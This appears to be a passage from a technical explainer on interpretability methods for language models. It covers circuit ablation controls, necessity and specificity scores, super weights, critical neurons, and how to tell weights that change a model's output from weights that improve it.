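1. Score every component on 1,000 examples with a fast estimate of activation patching, and keep the top 10% for each example.
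2. Define the task's circuit as the components that appear in at least half of these lists.
3. Zero the circuit and measure accuracy on 200 new examples.
4. Do the same with an equal number of random components of the same types from outside the circuit.
5. Zero the circuits of the other five tasks, one at a time, and measure accuracy on the original task.

The necessity score from step 4 is the extra accuracy lost by removing the circuit instead of the random components, divided by the model's original accuracy. The specificity gap from step 5 is the drop in accuracy from removing the task's own circuit minus the average drop from removing another task's circuit.

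A circuit can have a high necessity score and a specificity gap near zero. Suppose a model's accuracy at addition is 90%, and it falls to 20% without the addition circuit, 80% without random components and 21% without the circuit for science questions. The necessity score is (80 − 20)/90 = 0.67, which on its own looks like strong evidence for an addition circuit. If the other tasks' circuits do as much damage as the science one, the specificity gap is only 1 point.

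Li and Subramani found something close to this when the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks. They estimated the patching effects with two methods, EAP-IG, which averages gradients at several points between two prompts, and RelP, which uses modified gradients. Reuse is the share of an example's list that belongs to the task's circuit.

| Components | Estimate | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap (points) |
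|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

The coarse circuits were consistent across examples but hardly specific to their tasks. The neuron circuits were task-specific but contained only a small fraction of the neurons that mattered on any one example. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they used mean ablation instead of zero ablation.

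This is partly because the coarse circuits consist largely of the same MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit under EAP-IG contained about 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and no attention heads. Zeroing nearly every MLP block should ruin almost any task, so the small gap in this model may be due more to the size of the components than to a mechanism the tasks share. Only about two MLP blocks are outside the circuit, too few for a random control of the same size and type.

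With RelP, which selected a smaller share of MLP blocks, the gap rose to about 13 points in the two Gemma models but remained close to zero in the Llama and Qwen models. The overlap therefore isn't limited to EAP-IG in Gemma.

There were exceptions in both directions. Ablating components that belonged to the addition circuit but not to another task's circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy at addition and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks. Ablating the neuron circuit for indirect object identification left accuracy on that task unchanged.

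An experiment with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Removing the features that recurred across the indirect-object examples did not hurt the model's performance, but removing each example's own top features made the model far less likely to predict the right name. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that determine the name vary by example.

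Groups of attention heads can still be specific to one skill. Bair and colleagues found such a group for mathematics after excluding heads whose removal damaged many skills at once, a step that circuit searches usually omit. Li and Subramani's tasks also did not include generating longer text or solving problems in several steps, where the pattern may be different.

### A single weight that every task needs

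In the extreme case of general damage, removing a single parameter, called a super weight, can wreck a model. Researchers at Apple found that Llama-7B could no longer produce meaningful text after they removed one weight from an early MLP. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, some larger than this one, made the model only slightly worse.

The super weight therefore passes a control for size. It would also appear necessary for almost any task, so a researcher who tested only arithmetic could mistake it for an arithmetic weight. Its role seems to be general. It produces a very large activation that persists through later layers, much like the massive activations that Sun and colleagues studied, and helps suppress common function words. Without it, the model assigns much higher probability to these words and lower probability to words with more content.

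*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) repeated the test in five models with published super-weight locations. Zeroing one to six weights made each model's predictions collapse. In OLMo-1B, perplexity rose from 13.09 to 47,951, and accuracy on four-choice science questions fell from 60.6% to 27.0%, close to guessing. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so measuring accuracy alone would have greatly underestimated the damage.

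In five other models, zeroing two weights had almost no effect. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the collapse is not universal, but they chose these weights by size, whereas the original method looks for weights that cause spikes in activation. The original work had already found that many larger weights could be removed without harm, so these five models may still have super weights. The result also confirms that size is a poor way to find them.

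Small groups of neurons can have a similar effect. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, zeroed neurons in 21 models, starting with those that responded most to noise in the input. They asked one model with 70 billion parameters for the capital of France. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 with one neuron zeroed, 0.46 with two and 0.000005 with three.

Zeroing a few neurons chosen in the same way as these three also made the models far worse at predicting ordinary text, so the result on that one question is not enough to show that the three neurons store the fact. Qin and colleagues interpret the neurons as critical to the model's basic abilities. Mean ablation would help to show whether the damage came only from removing the neurons' average activation.

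### Changing the output and improving it

A large change in the output does not show that the component was helping. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) measures a weight's effectiveness and helpfulness separately. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the network's output probabilities. Helpfulness is how much removing the weight raises the average loss, so a negative value means that the weight makes the predictions worse.

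They studied a one-layer transformer from Anthropic with 2.9 million parameters. Instead of its original parameters, they examined virtual weights, which describe the direct effect of one part of the network on another, such as the effect of the current token on the logit of a possible next token. They estimated effectiveness as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

where $a$ lists what the weight adds to each logit, and the variance weights each token by its probability $p$. If a weight adds 1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.5, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the estimate is 0.125. If the token's probability is only 0.001, the estimate is about 0.0005. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if the rest of the network makes its preferred token very unlikely.

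For example, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" in this network raises the score of "utions". This token never follows "IN" in the training text, so whenever the connection changes the output, it makes the prediction worse. Turner and colleagues explain the connection as interference, a side effect of packing many connections into a small residual stream. It was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN", which support plausible continuations in capital letters.

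Across the whole network, the weights with the largest effect on the output were overwhelmingly helpful. Weights with middling effects were a mix of helpful and harmful, so a researcher could not tell whether one was useful just from seeing that it changed the output. Removing the 70% of weights with the smallest effects raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (units of log-probability).

These results come from a single-layer network without normalisation and may not carry over to large models. Each virtual weight is a product of several matrices, so removing one has no equivalent in the network's original parameters. Measuring helpfulness over all text also can't show that a weight serves a particular task, because a super weight is both effective and helpful but helps on almost all text.

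### Controls for each explanation

- Any edit of that size at that place would hurt: compare the edit with size-matched nulls, using several shuffles and a second kind of null.
- Removing that many components would hurt, whichever they were: remove random components of the same number and type.
- The edit hurts every task: measure its effect on unrelated tasks and on ordinary text.
- Every task depends on much the same components: ablate the circuits of other tasks and measure the original task.
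- The component changes the output without improving it: measure the loss or accuracy as well as the size of the change.
- A block seems to carry no content because other blocks make up for its loss: ablate them as a group, and compare the damage with nulls that preserve the angles between their perturbations.
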